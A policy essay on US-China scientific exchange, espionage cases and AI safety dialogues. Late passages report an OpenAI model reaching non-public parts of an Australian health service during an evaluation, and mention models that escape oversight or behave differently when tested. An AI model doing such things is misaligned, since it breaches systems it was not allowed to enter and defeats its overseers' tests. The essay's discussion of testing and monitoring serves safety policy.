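The FSB has kept arresting scientists for treason. Memorial reports charges against more than a dozen specialists in hypersonic flight who had worked on a joint project with a Belgian institute from 2011 to 2013. Cooperation with Europe was respectable at the time, and the specialists could not have known that investigators would later treat it as a crime.

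### China's licensing system

China was selective about its foreign partners long before it had a law on the subject. Hecker writes that the US academy's China committee, set up in 1966, made little progress at first because the Chinese preferred groups such as the Federation of American Scientists, which often criticized American nuclear policy.

A law on foreign nongovernmental organizations, in force since January 2017, turned this kind of selection into a procedure. An American foundation that wants to pay for an arms control course at a Chinese university can register an office with the police, but it first needs the consent of a sponsor, a Chinese government body or other approved organization that agrees to supervise its work. The sponsor must then approve its plans every year. If the foundation does not want an office, a Chinese partner can apply to run a temporary activity of up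 to a year. Chinese institutions may not accept money from a foreign group that has done neither. The police can question the group's staff, copy its files and examine its bank accounts, and they can bar it from the country by putting it on a list of "unwelcome" organizations.

The law's stated purpose is to regulate foreign groups, protect their lawful rights and promote exchange. This is partly true, since many foreign groups had worked in China without clear legal status. The law also leaves academic exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities under separate rules. Stanford's workshops with Chinese weapons scientists were still running in 2022, and Ford was still funding Peking University in 2024.

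Most American grants for arms control in China had stopped by 2014, before the law, but the law would make them hard to revive. A ministry that agrees to sponsor a foundation will be responsible for what the foundation does. Few ministries would want to be responsible for a course on nuclear weapons, so the police may never need to refuse anyone.

Chinese state employees need their employer's approval to go abroad. According to Hecker, the travel rules tightened sharply in 2013, and nearly all of Stanford's workshops after that took place in Beijing. The change coincided with Xi Jinping's campaign against official extravagance, so it may not have been aimed at arms control. In 2016 the government relaxed the limits on academics' trips, but the workshops stayed in Beijing. Meeting there made it easier for the Chinese side to bring young researchers and for the authorities to monitor the meetings.

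In July 2023, China's revised counter-espionage law took effect. It extended the previous law's coverage of state secrets and intelligence to any other documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests," a phrase it doesn't define. It also lets the authorities stop suspects from leaving the country. A Chinese analyst who gives an American colleague an unpublished estimate of missile numbers can't be sure whether this is legal, even if every figure in it came from a magazine. In May 2023, police raided Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations with experts, and state television accused foreign clients of using it to get secrets from people in the defense industry. Chinese officials say that the law targets spies and doesn't threaten normal exchanges.

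Foreigners are also losing access to written sources. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Americans who study China's nuclear forces had relied on such material, partly because so few Chinese experts could talk to them.

China has also imprisoned experts with foreign ties. Hua Di, a missile specialist, left for the United States in 1989 and worked at Stanford with John Lewis. Police arrested him when he returned to China in early 1998. A court sentenced him to 15 years for revealing state secrets. A higher court overturned the verdict, but a second trial ended in a ten-year sentence. Stanford said his articles on Chinese missiles used public sources. Sutyagin later made the same defense, also without success.

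### What applies to AI researchers

Leading Chinese AI researchers mostly work for private companies or universities, and until recently they could travel fairly freely. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were advising top AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travelers would reveal secrets about Chinese AI, or that the United States would have them detained as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, describe whom they had met. Because this was advice and not a published law, researchers would have to guess the consequences of ignoring it.

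China also restricts what AI developers may send abroad. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including the algorithms that recommend content to app users. A company needs a license to transfer a listed technology to a foreigner. The government said the change would help protect national economic security. Many observers thought the revision was meant to block a forced sale of TikTok's American business, since a buyer would have wanted the algorithm.

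Such controls could also hinder safety research. If a Chinese company wanted a foreign institute to examine an unreleased model on the institute's computers, the model would have to leave China, and the company might need a license if the model contained a listed technology. Foreign testers could still query a model that stayed on Chinese computers, but they would learn less about how it works.

### Was foreign money to blame?

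Russia stigmatized and expelled experts and groups with foreign ties, while China licensed foreign funders and absorbed the experts into its own institutions. Neither country followed this pattern in every case. Russia let the PIR Center back in once it gave up foreign money, and China imprisoned Hua Di. By the time Russia began to rebuild state control in the 2000s, foreign foundations had been funding independent groups there for a decade. China had less to expel because it never had a sizable independent arms control group.

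Foreign money made some Russian groups vulnerable. Russia put the PIR Center on the foreign agent list for taking it and removed the center after it stopped. But Pivovarov's offense was mostly what he said, and many of the scientists accused of treason worked at state institutes. Refusing foreign grants would have protected a group from the 2012 law as first written, but the FSB could still have pursued its members.

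In China, the weapons institute IAPCM took MacArthur's money from 1988 to 2005 with no known trouble. Its superiors knew its foreign partners and could stop the work at any time. This suggests that the state's control over the recipient mattered more than the source of the money. MacArthur's experience with the Russian Education Ministry shows that official approval can fade over time.

A fair test would need an independent Russian arms control group that had never taken foreign money, and there does not seem to have been one. The Russian state would not have funded criticism of its nuclear policy, and after what happened to Dynasty, doing so would have been dangerous for a rich Russian.

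## US counterintelligence and scientific exchange with China

The US government has also worried about what its experts tell foreigners and what foreign visitors take home. During the Cold War, those visitors were Soviet. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) named several Soviet scientists who had used academic visits to study subjects of military value. Sergei Gubin, for example, went to the University of Michigan in the mid-1970s to study fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then detonate it. His host advised the US Navy on the same weapons, and Gubin kept working on them after he went home.

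Defenders of the exchanges said visitors could read most of this in journals. The foundation replied that the Soviets were good at theory but had trouble turning it into hardware, and that practical know-how passes mainly through personal contact. It also thought the exchanges were lopsided. The oldest program exchanged 1,742 Americans for 1,770 Soviets from 1958 to 1983, but many of the Soviets came from engineering institutes that trained weapons specialists, while the typical American was a young scholar of Soviet politics, history or languages.

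The foundation was arguing for a policy, and its examples show what visitors studied but not which weapons they improved. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, said in 1983 that the exchanges also benefited the United States by giving its intelligence agencies specialists with firsthand knowledge of Soviet society. None of the Soviet visitors the foundation named had come for arms control talks. But its point about know-how was a good one, and critics of exchange with China later relied on it.

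### What the Cox Report alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. It investigated whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. That October the committee also began looking into possible spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories, and this part of its report got most of the attention when the unclassified version came out in May 1999.

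*PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), the nuclear chapter of the House Select Committee's report, alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a small, advanced warhead carried on submarine missiles. The committee said the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources" and that Chinese spies were almost certainly still inside the laboratories.

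It also counted scientific contacts as part of the spying. It said China used a "mosaic" approach, in which many people each collect a small piece of information and somebody in China fits the pieces together. On this theory, an ordinary conversation at a conference could do damage even if nobody revealed a secret, so every exchange was suspect.

The best evidence was an official Chinese document, marked secret, that a man brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on other warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Its analysts still concluded that the document contained real American design information, though it is unclear why China would have wanted Washington to know that.

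### The damage assessment

The intelligence agencies had already published a more cautious account. A team of analysts and weapon designers studied how much American information had helped China, and a panel under David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed and agreed with their work. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), China obtained classified information through espionage, which "probably accelerated" its weapons program by steering its designers away from less promising approaches. But China had also learned from publications, press leaks, declassified documents, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research. The team could not determine how much each had contributed.

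"We can't determine how much they got," a senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999). He said the experts did not know whether China had obtained blueprints or had just heard things at conferences. The team also thought China was more likely to have used American information to inform its own designs than to have copied American warheads, according to the newspaper's *China Spying Systematic, Extensive, Panel Concludes*.

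The 1999 assessment found that the spying had not yet led China to deploy any new nuclear weapon. That finding became less reassuring later, because the warheads China tested in the 1990s eventually allowed it to put several on one missile. The stolen information may have helped China do this, but there is too little public evidence to show how much.

In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), Jeremiah's panel also called for a separate study of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It warned the government not to lose the value of these contacts for safety, command and control, and nonproliferation. Hecker writes that the government, and Congress in particular, totally ignored this advice. No one had done the study when the laboratories' joint program with China ended.

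### The Stanford critique

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues examined the allegations one by one in *The Cox Committee Report* (December 1999). Panofsky wrote that the committee had presented no evidence for its central charge beyond the 1995 document. He added that the neutron bomb, one of the designs China allegedly stole, was meant to stop massed tanks and had little to do with China's position against the United States. He also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. His argument about testing is weaker than it looks, because China kept testing until July 1996 and the committee suspected that those tests had used the stolen designs.

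The critics were not neutral, since Panofsky and Michael May, the editor, had taken part in the arms control talks with China, and Marco Di Capua ran the Livermore laboratory's work on China. But they were right that the committee had been careless. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that some statements in the report would not stand up to scrutiny. For instance, the committee wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, although it had deployed three kinds.

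Johnston found a more serious mistake in the chapter on Chinese politics, where the committee claimed that China's sixteen-character policy made the whole civilian economy serve the military. According to Johnston, the policy applied only to military-industrial enterprises that were starting to make civilian goods, and these produced about 5 percent of China's industrial output.

Panofsky's broader complaint in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* was that the committee had listed the drawbacks of scientific contact without trying to weigh them against the benefits.

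| Charge | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| China stole classified warhead information | True, according to both the committee and the intelligence agencies |
| The thefts saved China years | They probably saved some time, but nobody has shown how much |
| The W-88 information came from Los Alamos | Unproven; prosecutors never charged anyone with giving it to China |
| Contacts with scientists helped China's program | They contributed, in an unknown proportion |
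| Satellite companies broke export rules | Loral settled for $14 million in 2002, and Hughes had to pay $32 million |

### Wen Ho Lee

On March 6, 1999, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear weapons.

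In December prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felonies. A speaker quoted in the Congressional Record (2000), who considered Lee a security risk, lists 39 counts of mishandling restricted data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Those counts carried a possible life sentence. The other 20 were for unlawfully obtaining or keeping defense information. Prosecutors did not charge Lee with giving anything to China.

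Prosecutors could prove that Wen Ho Lee had moved weapons codes from a secure computer to an unsecured one and copied them onto portable tapes. They told the judge that Lee was too dangerous to release, and he spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58. Lee swore that he had destroyed the tapes and never let anyone else have them. The judge apologized to him and said that the executive branch had led the court "astray".

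That month, the *Times* admitted that it should have pushed harder to find the weaknesses in the FBI's case. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, still calls Lee's security violations "egregious" and says they went on for years while the FBI was supposed to be watching. Lee's plea also spared the government from discussing nuclear secrets at a public trial, which is one reason not to treat a lack of espionage convictions as proof that no espionage occurred.

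### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to coordinate its cases against Chinese economic espionage, trade secret theft and related crimes. The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 of them in December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers stealing secrets for a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Another 23 were about "research integrity." In most of these, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or money from their universities or from the agencies that funded them.

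About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, a low figure, but some cases were still pending, and many of the accused hackers and intelligence officers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) covered only espionage and trade secret cases outside universities and found four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 prosecutions.

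The cases against professors did the most to discredit the program. Elizabeth Rowe, a law professor, found that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage, although the public had come to think of them as spies. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021. The following January the government dropped its case against Gang Chen of MIT after admitting that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. It did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) describes his crimes as lying to the FBI about his ties to China and leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. Those are real offenses, though much less serious than stealing secrets, and agencies that award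 grants need to know who else is paying a scientist.

Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases but that grouping them under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" of bias. His office would supervise academic cases and ask whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it had any connection to national security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would usually not face charges.

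Bias is harder to establish. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of Economic Espionage Act cases, found differences in conviction rates that suggest prosecutors charge innocent Asian defendants more often than innocent defendants of other races. But the study could not rule out that Chinese Americans were committing three times as much espionage as before 2009.

The effects on scientists are clearer. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found widespread fear, which led many to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. They also examined the affiliations on 2.3 million papers and found a steady rise in the number of such scientists moving back to China. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and better-funded Chinese universities would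 have drawn some scientists home anyway.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* covers a separate set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. After those investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Of 12 scientists interviewed for the study, two had lost NIH funding for several years, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, so the investigations affected many people who had not been accused of anything.

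### Visas, laboratories and grants

In May 2020 President Trump also issued a proclamation barring some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. It applies to those who have worked or studied at, or taken money from, an organization that supports "military-civil fusion," Beijing's policy of making civilian science available to the military. It exempts undergraduates. The Biden administration kept the rule. The government has not published a list of the organizations.

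Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, defended the proclamation in *Technology Transfers to the PRC Military and U.S. Countermeasures* (2020). He gave the example of a student who claimed to come from a civilian institution but was an expert on anti-satellite weapons, with an address at a college for army officers. He noted that a 2017 Chinese law requires every citizen to help the intelligence services, so even a well-meaning visitor might have no choice. He expected few refusals. The government had referred only a fraction of the more than 1.5 million Chinese visitors in 2019 for this kind of screening.

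The rule would nonetheless exclude many of the people whom arms control programs once invited. Li Bin and Sun Xiangli, who both came from the weapons institute IAPCM, would almost certainly need an exemption today. The proclamation covers only student and exchange visas, so a Chinese weapons scientist could still attend a short meeting but could not easily spend a year learning how Americans think about arms control.

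In 2019 the Energy Department barred its employees and contractors from Chinese talent programs, which pay scientists to bring their skills to China. Congress then went further, and since April 2025 Chinese citizens have needed a waiver to enter the parts of the weapons laboratories that are closed to the public.

Grant rules have tightened too. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act bars members of such talent programs from federally funded research projects. In September 2025 the House passed a measure that would have denied federal science money to researchers with recent ties to certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill that December. The two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research, and the United States excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

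Visa policy has been less consistent. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later, President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

### AI companies

Most advanced AI research takes place in companies, where student visa rules and grant conditions have little effect. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Limits on what each employee can copy would have been more likely to work than background checks, which might not have caught him because he apparently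 began copying the files some years after Google hired him.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies were vetting staff and job candidates more strictly because of worries about Chinese spying. Preventing espionage is harder for them than it was for the nuclear laboratories. Los Alamos could require every weapon designer to be an American citizen with a security clearance, but AI companies depend heavily on researchers born in China. A trained model is also a very large file that works as soon as it is stolen, whereas someone who steals a warhead drawing still has to build and test the warhead.

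Some losses don't involve a visitor or employee. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fake accounts to question its models and train their own on the answers.

### How strong is the security case?

Critics of exchange have at least one good example. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had discussed classified research on laser fusion with Chinese weapons scientists in a Beijing hotel in 1985. The government had declassified much of the laser work by the time he confessed. He also admitted lying about a 1997 trip on which he lectured at IAPCM. Lee had gone to China as a visiting scientist, and his hosts asked for help as colleagues, so this loss was possible because of the same friendliness that makes exchanges useful.

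Chinese intelligence has also used policy research as a cover. In 2017 a man claiming to work for a Shanghai think tank recruited Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer. Mallory sold him secrets and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Americans invited by a Chinese institute to discuss security policy therefore have good reason to check who sent the invitation.

There is plenty of other evidence of spying. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported incidents, about three quarters of them from 2010 or later, though some of the increase may come from better reporting. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that hacking, insider theft and research partnerships used as cover for technology transfer are all part of one Chinese campaign. If so, judging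 each visitor separately would miss part of the danger.

Jeremiah's panel, which also wanted to keep the scientific contacts, made the most persuasive argument for tighter security. It observed that stolen secrets had done limited damage because American research stayed ahead of anyone who copied it. As that lead shrinks, each theft does more damage. An AI company only months ahead of its Chinese rivals could lose its whole lead in a single theft.

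All this supports protecting secrets, but it doesn't show that excluding people by nationality is a good way to do it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, at least 583 of whom were born there. It concluded that the damage from foreign-born spies did not justify a broad ban on Chinese travel and immigration, but that the government should keep excluding people it suspects. In one case on the CSIS list, hackers stole nuclear test and design data from a Navy weapons center in 2003.

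### What exclusion costs

Exclusion can also give a rival the experts it needs. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on American missiles during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist, then kept him from leaving the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led the creation of its missile program. China would have built missiles without him, but probably more slowly.

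Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates stay for years, so the United States also loses future researchers when fewer students come. According to Simon, Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. His figures for 2024–25 imply about 266,000, or 29 percent fewer. The pandemic and China's improving universities explain some of the drop, so it does not measure the effect of the restrictions. Nearly a quarter of the remaining students were in mathematics and computer science, so further losses would fall heavily on the fields that AI companies recruit from.

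Simon favors keeping most research open while putting tight controls on a few clearly defined subjects. That is easier in nuclear weapons research, where the government has classified designs since the 1940s, than in AI. For example, a method for finding out a model's capabilities can help researchers test the model for dangerous abilities but also make it more powerful.

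## US–China dialogues on AI safety

American and Chinese experts began regular unofficial talks on AI and national security in 2019 and have continued them through three American administrations. Their governments did not hold official talks until 2024. They met once that year and resumed the talks in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations.

### The unofficial dialogues

One of the oldest unofficial dialogues on AI is between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, the two institutes that wrote the AI glossaries. Its members, mostly scholars and former officials, meet in private. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, helped organize the early rounds.

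Two American members who used to work in government, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, describe the talks in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says the dialogue depends on mutual interest because neither government trusts the other on AI. Hass says some meetings seem to achieve nothing and are then followed by sudden progress. Edelman thinks the main advantage of unofficial talks is that governments can adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. He also says officials have no time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours.

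Tsinghua CISS (2025) reports on a November 2025 meeting in Dubai that was apparently part of this series. More than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control." Tiers could prevent some misunderstandings. If one government treats an escaped AI model as a software fault and the other treats it as a national emergency, each will misjudge how the other responds.

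The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more like the early Pugwash conferences, in that well-known computer scientists meet for a few days and sign a public statement. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helped convene the first meeting in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five red lines for AI systems: they should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers. The group met again in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.

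These statements show what senior Chinese scientists are willing to sign publicly, which nobody can learn from a private meeting. But neither government appears to have adopted the red lines, and the Chinese signatories probably took little risk, since Chinese leaders also say that humans must control AI.

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had also met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with both governments' knowledge.

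Other dialogues cover AI along with trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of one such series, held in Beijing that October. The participants, who included people from industry, talked off the record but published a text that both sides accepted. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), people from the Asia Society and other Americans met representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda.

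### Who deserves credit for the 2024 nuclear statement

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' most specific agreement on AI, and supporters of unofficial dialogue sometimes say that such talks helped make it possible.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. By then Brookings and CISS had been discussing military AI for five years, and earlier in 2024 they had published definitions of terms such as "meaningful human control." Chinese specialists could therefore have told their government what Americans meant by the phrase.

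But the American government did not need professors to suggest the idea. It had made the same commitment for its own weapons in 2022, together with Britain and France, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China gave up very little by agreeing, because its leaders already keep nuclear weapons under tight central control and presumably don't want a computer to launch them.

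It is harder to explain why Xi agreed that November and not earlier. In the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, credits the official talks held in Geneva that May. But the Carnegie Endowment says those talks brought no meaningful progress, and Hass calls them "shambolic." Biden was also about to leave office, and both leaders may have wanted something to show for their last meeting. China had suspended official arms control talks in July, so a statement about AI let it say something about nuclear weapons without resuming the talks.

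In the 2026 podcast, Hass and Edelman spend several minutes defending unofficial dialogue to skeptics without mentioning the 2024 statement. They would have had good reason to mention it if they thought they had helped bring it about, although they may have kept quiet to protect their Chinese partners. The unofficial talks probably made the wording more familiar in Beijing, but nobody has published evidence that they changed the decision.

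The statement also leaves a lot out. For example, a human can make the final decision to launch but rely on an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would prefer that the two governments agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risks, then bring in the other nuclear powers.

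### The official talks

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk. China treated them more as a way to stabilize overall relations, much like earlier climate talks. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator had supporting roles. The Americans brought technical experts, but Hass says nobody had done the diplomatic work of agreeing on an agenda.

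Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Mythos, a model Anthropic had released a month earlier, had alarmed both governments with its unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could begin in four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

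The talks took about four months to arrange. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation while China was still deciding which ministries to send. China reportedly wanted technical rather than political talks, but it was trade negotiators who met in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

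During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two presidents agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." Chinese statements kept using "artificial intelligence," and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) never mentions super intelligence.

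It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19 during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments said afterwards that AI had come up, but neither seems to have announced a separate session. A caption in Gilad Abiri's November 24 commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin still gave November as the date of the next round. Officials may have talked about AI on the sidelines of the summit and counted that as the exchange.

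No scientist appears in the public accounts of the 2026 talks. Either side could have brought technical staff without naming them, but officials whose main job was tariffs led both delegations. Trade officials can agree to exchange warnings about dangerous models, but they would need engineers to work out what should trigger a warning.

Bessent announced one new result from Shenzhen, an agreement that would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions," then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Many weapons that choose their own targets would break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts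 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said, without mentioning the military, that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Agenda for November | Testing models before release, human control, incident alerts | Grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, a voice for more countries |
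| Military use | A human must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Global rules | The United States rejects global governance of AI | More countries should take part |

The Chinese agenda in the table comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian. This social media account is linked to China's state broadcaster, so the agenda may not match what Chinese negotiators proposed.

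### The incident line

The incident channel can be compared with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent said in November that it would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

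A recent accident shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If it had broken into a Chinese government database instead, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might well have taken it for an attack. A quick warning from Washington could have prevented that mistake, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and the government had thought it serious enough to report.

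The Chinese would also have to believe the warning, because a government caught hacking could blame an escaped model. An engineer could check the claim against the logs, but a company would be reluctant to hand them over. Yuyuan Tantian suggests settling in advance how quickly each side must report, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes a looser start, with the two sides discussing incidents using public information and adding more as they go. His approach is more likely to get agreement, but public information might not be enough in the first hours of a crisis.

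Some of these ideas came up in unofficial circles first. Participants in the Dubai meeting discussed tiers of risk ten months before the governments agreed on the channel. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of CISS, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings talks, publicly called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. This order is consistent with experts supplying ideas to their governments, but the hotline is a famous precedent, and officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed an alert system before the September summit. Xiao may also have known what her government was likely to accept.

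### What the two sides can safely discuss

A conversation about AI safety can do harm in two ways. The first is that one side teaches the other how to build more dangerous systems, which *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls proliferation. The second is unintended disclosure, when one side reveals how capable its systems already are. For example, an American who explains a better training method is causing proliferation, while one who mentions that a secret model can design a computer virus is disclosing a capability, even if the Chinese learn nothing about how to build such a model.

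The institute lists subjects that should avoid both problems:

- how companies assess risks, test models and hire outside auditors before release
- what each country has learned from regulating AI
- red lines, and what international institutions might be needed
- how an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe
- how to keep dangerous systems from spreading to other countries
- safety methods that do little to make a model more capable, such as detecting unusual behavior or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact

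Testing needs the most care. A full test of whether a model can help make biological weapons lists what a weapon maker would need to know, so sharing it could be dangerous. The score would reveal what the model can do. But two laboratories can compare how they choose testers, or what they do when a model fails, without exchanging the questions or the scores. The institute does favor sharing technical details of one kind of test, which looks for abilities that could help a model escape human oversight. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests similar subjects in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), including how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build sealed environments that contain them.

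RAND, an American research organization, compares sharing AI safety methods with sharing electronic locks for nuclear weapons, which Harold Agnew's Chinese hosts once asked for but did not get. A lock protects everyone from a rogue officer without making a warhead more powerful. It could still help a rival's military, because a government that trusts its locks may be willing to spread its weapons out and keep them ready to fire. Similarly, a reliable way to monitor AI agents would reduce accidents, but an army that had one might also use more agents.

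The comparison also suggests sharing principles instead of equipment. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of locks on nuclear weapons so that the Soviet Union could build its own, but they did not give away the designs. After 2001, when the United States was helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, the *New York Times* reported that Pakistani officials feared American locks might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese laboratory would have the same worry about American monitoring software, but it could read a published method and write its own code.

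But AI methods are easier to copy than locks, and it is harder to tell which are purely for safety. Training a model to follow its developers' instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The institute therefore lists only methods with few such side effects, and experts can reasonably disagree about which methods qualify.

### Complaints on both sides

Hass says he has often heard officials doubt that people outside government can achieve anything in such talks. The usual worry about the Chinese participants is that they are scholars whom the leadership may ignore. Edelman concedes that unofficial talks don't offer more access than official ones. Chan thinks the official dialogue matters mainly because it gives the Chinese "that kind of green light from the top." Her view fits the history of nuclear talks, which Zhu Guangya could not begin until the Central Military Commission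 approved. With approval, Chinese companies and ministries could send people who know how their models work, though these people would presumably also get instructions.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is not yet a suitable model for AI because the US and China disagree about the risks and lack the data such negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines.

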